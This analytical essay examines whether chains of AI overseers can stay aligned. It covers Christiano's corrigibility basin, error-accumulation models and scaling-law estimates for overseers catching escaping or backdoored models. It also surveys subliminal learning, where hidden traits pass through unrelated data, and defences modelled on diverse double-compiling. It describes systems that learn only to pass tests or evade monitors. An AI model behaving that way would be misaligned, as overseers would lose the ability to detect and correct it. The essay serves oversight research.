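Suppose an AI system has a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences. If it builds a successor that shares its own preferences, it passes on the distortion, and later systems may add more. A corrigible system instead tries to build a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. Even without knowing exactly what those are, it can know that the overseer would want the distortion reduced. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same good result, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a broad basin of attraction. He compares a series of such systems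 to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

A simple model, which is not Christiano's, shows how much this would help. Let $e_N$ be the distortion in Agent N, and let each generation keep a fraction $\lambda$ of it and add a new random error $s_N$:

$$e_{N+1}=\lambda e_N+s_N.$$

If the new errors have a typical size of 1 and nothing corrects them ($\lambda=1$), the distortion typically reaches 10 after 100 generations and keeps growing. If each generation removes half of the distortion it inherits ($\lambda=\tfrac12$), the typical distortion settles at about 1.15, however long the chain is.

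The model assumes that correction keeps working. Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a system could push it out of the basin, and that a system trained to be corrigible might not be corrigible on unusual inputs. He therefore did not rely on learned corrigibility to protect against failures of reliability.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Christiano's wider plan in 2018. His first objection was that a team can be unsafe even if every member is safe. Honest people could carry out the steps of a huge calculation that none of them understands, and their honesty would not affect what the calculation does. Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. He thought harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to build weak agents that avoid them and to combine those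 agents in ways that don't introduce them.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that a program does its job than to check that it does nothing else. A program might solve a Rubik's Cube while secretly using the computer's memory chips to transmit a radio signal. Christiano responded that a smarter overseer could examine how the weaker agent reached its output, perhaps with help from a model that shares the agent's weights and explains its reasoning. He also wanted methods for finding inputs on which an agent would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would largely give up on the plan if either proved impossible. Bowkis and colleagues' argument suggests, however, that shared weights may give the explaining model the agent's blind spots along with access to its reasoning.

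A third objection was to corrigibility itself. Yudkowsky thought that deferring to people is an unnatural way for a very intelligent system to think. He compared such a system to one that reasons well about everything else but still believes that 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but further reflection would tend to remove the false belief (51 is $3\times17$), and Yudkowsky doubted that training on human examples would produce deference that survived such reflection.

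Christiano replied that the system has to avoid failures from which people can't recover, and can leave a wide margin around them, but does not have to match a complicated target exactly. He hoped that safety methods would scale as encryption software does. The first working version of that software takes a lot of effort, but users can then choose longer keys as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

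Another participant in the discussion found a gap in the inductive step. An overseer that is good at checking agents on average could still miss the fault in the one agent it has to check next. Christiano proposed devoting about half of the overseer's training to checking the current agent, so that failing at this would noticeably lower its average performance. But he hoped to conclude only that the agent is safe in most steps, so a long chain could still include an unsafe agent.

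### What would have to hold under noise

The basin claim resembles the claim that a cellular automaton is an eroder, meaning that without noise it removes every finite patch of errors. None of these authors draws the comparison, but it helps identify what the argument is missing, because an eroder does not necessarily survive continual noise. Monotone two-state eroders do, by Toom's theorem, but the 1978 rule of Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin, which is not monotone, fails under strongly biased noise.

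Showing that the basin survives noise would first require showing that correction acts on every kind of distortion. Correction in a corrigible system depends on the overseer or the system itself noticing that something is wrong, whereas a wrong cell in Toom's grid counts as wrong whether or not anyone notices. If nobody can detect a certain kind of distortion, then $\lambda=1$ for that kind, even if it is close to zero for all the others. Training for approval might also push hidden distortions steadily in one direction. If it adds 0.1 per generation, the total is 10 after 100 generations, even with every visible fault under control.

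*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this objection with an analogy to a cargo ship. The builders can test their ship only on a lake, but it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, and the builders can fix those. After that, they will learn very little from more tests. They need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, including how much stress large waves put on the hull.

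An AI system might first face conditions its tests didn't cover after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought at length about its own aims. Developers can train away each fault they see beforehand, but this may only teach the system to pass the tests. The system could warn them about faults it knows of, but it may not know how its aims would change under new conditions.

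The essay concludes that iterating in this way is almost certain to fail. That estimate is much less secure than the argument for it, because it comes from imagining many hidden flaws and judging how likely each one is, which the essay admits could exaggerate the danger. The essay also says that better tests and better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds, but predicts that those gains would run out quickly.

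Errors also have to be corrected faster than new ones arrive, and large shocks have to be rare. If it takes a distortion greater than 5 to push a system out of the basin, ordinary errors of size 1 will rarely do so, but one bad training run might. A system outside the basin may pass on its own aims very reliably, just as Toom's rule preserves a grid in which every cell is wrong.

### Putting numbers on a chain of overseers

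In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and rated the players using Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system whose general ability is 400 points above that of the first trusted overseer. The calculation allows intermediate systems, each of which becomes the next overseer if the one before it succeeds, and uses the number of steps that works best.

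| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. As the gap grows beyond 400 points, success rates generally fall further, and Debate levels off near 50%.

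Their formula shows why intermediate steps help only up to a point. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer, who would have a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability. With $n$ equal steps, the opponent's lead at each step is $800/n-400$ points, so the chance that every step succeeds is

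$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(800/n-400)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 88% | 13% |

For a gap of 800 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time. Smaller steps are individually safer, but even a tiny step has a 9% risk of failure, and these risks add up as the number of steps grows. If the gap doubles to 1,600 points, the best plan has eight steps and succeeds 11% of the time, the square of 33%.

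The risks in Gács's hierarchy stay small because each level is far more reliable than the one below. A chain of overseers could keep its risks small in the same way if each step were safer than the last. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the overseers' skill rose faster with general ability than their opponents' did. If this continued indefinitely, the risks would shrink from step to step, and the chance of success would stay above some fixed level however long the chain was. But Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to level off eventually, and they found the opposite trend in Backdoor Code.

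The percentages are poor forecasts for real systems. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that one step's failure doesn't affect the next. They also told models to act as adversaries, and those models were much weaker than today's. Even a far lower risk adds up if a developer repeats the whole process and any failure is permanent. At a 1% risk per round, the chance of avoiding failure for 69 rounds is about 50%.

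### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trusted model can also pass on a flaw through training data that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. The second model often acquired the same favourite animal.

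The effect can be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a model chose "cat" 3.1% of the time before training and 2.9% of the time after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher model. When the numbers came from a teacher with a preference for cats, the student chose "cat" 91.1% of the time.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) summarises, concerns a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small step $d$ that makes it like cats more. Now the student trains to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in that output for any small change in the weights. The two outputs differ by about $Jd$, and for the standard squared-error measure, the student's step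 is a positive multiple of $J^{\mathsf T}Jd$. Its component in the teacher's direction has the sign of

$$d\cdot J^{\mathsf T}Jd=\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If $d$ was a gradient step toward liking cats, the student's step can't reduce its liking for cats and will usually increase it. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so this guarantee no longer holds.

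The effect is fragile in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The trait transferred well only when this set was neither too small nor too large, and it did not transfer when they trained all the weights. The test also had to resemble the training. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training data, but in only 13% without it.

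Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the trait also transferred in a small model when they trained all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. They then varied what teacher and student had in common. In the table, a run counts as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

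| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

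Different starting points therefore greatly weaken the effect but don't eliminate it. Filtering the data is also difficult. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia family of models and 5% to 36% remained in the OLMo family.

Traits can pass more easily from a teacher model to a student when the training data covers many topics, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes came to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite, so a developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the change.

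The experiment closest to AI oversight is Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each student model produced lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. The judge slightly preferred some lists for reasons connected with its favourite animal, and rewarding those lists moved the student toward favouring the same animal. Kim and Choi detected this shift in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals.

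A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by only about 7%, and the students' actual choices barely changed. But when Kim and Choi used judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers picked up those tendencies. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Those judges' preferences also affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the student in the same direction.

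*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* notes that much of this research assumes an unrealistic degree of similarity between the two models. The assumption is unrealistic for an outside attacker, but a developer who uses a model to train or judge another copy of itself creates this similarity. A new generation that starts from fresh weights would be less exposed.

### When an error changes the rule

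Faults in Gács's machine never change a cell's rule, but a mistake by the overseer in AI training can change the rule that the next system follows.

Suppose an AI judge approves a harmful shortcut 1% of the time, at random. A vote among three such independent judges would nearly always reject it. But if a developer trains the next judge on the first one's verdicts, the new judge might learn that the shortcut is acceptable. It and all its copies would then approve the shortcut every time, so voting would no longer help. This is worse than a single permanently broken cell, because training can copy the mistake into every running instance and then into the next generation.

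Freezing the judge's weights would keep new mistakes out of them, but existing mistakes would remain, and the judge would fall further behind the systems it has to assess.

Training can also repair the rule, which Gács's cells cannot do. A developer who discovers that a judge approves the shortcut can train it not to. The correction has to come from a source that doesn't share the mistake, and software engineers have studied how to use such a source.

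### A second compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Developers usually compile each new version of a compiler with an earlier version. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how this lets an attack survive from one generation to the next.

The attacker first adds two tricks to the compiler. When the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new compiler, it inserts both tricks. The attacker then deletes both from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the infected compiler will turn that clean source into another infected compiler. Recompiling the compiler with itself doesn't reveal the attack, because the result is what the infected version should produce.

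David A. Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. It involves a suspect compiler, A, and an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, X, should behave as A's source says it should, although its machine code will look different from A's because T translates differently.
2. Use X to compile the same source code again. Call the result Y.
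3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is an accurate translation of its source, X and A behave the same way, so they should produce identical machine code from the same input, and Y should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, Y will not contain the attack and will differ from A.

T only has to compile this one program correctly. It can be slow, have other bugs, or even contain a different attack that doesn't affect this program. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler's method therefore replaces trust in one compiler with the much weaker assumption that two unrelated compilers don't contain matching attacks.

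AI developers can't copy Wheeler's method directly, because a model has no source code that specifies how it should behave. Two fault-free training runs also produce different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of a fault. Even for compilers, an exact match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source.

In a looser version, a developer could train two students for the same task, one with the usual judge and one with a judge from an unrelated model family, and compare how they behave. If only the first student came to favor harsh answers, the usual judge would be the likely cause. Kim and Choi's results suggest that the second judge would be unlikely to pass on the same hidden trait in the same way.

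The two judges would still be less independent than two unrelated compilers can be. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between model families, and developers train different models on much of the same text and on feedback from people who share many biases. If both students behaved the same way, they might both be right, or both judges might have made the same mistake.

Facts that neither judge supplied can help tell these cases apart. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing research agents on projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so researchers already know the results. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, to show whether an oversight method helps non-experts reach the right answer. Neither test is possible for questions that no expert can yet answer, and the safety of a much more capable successor may be one of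 them.
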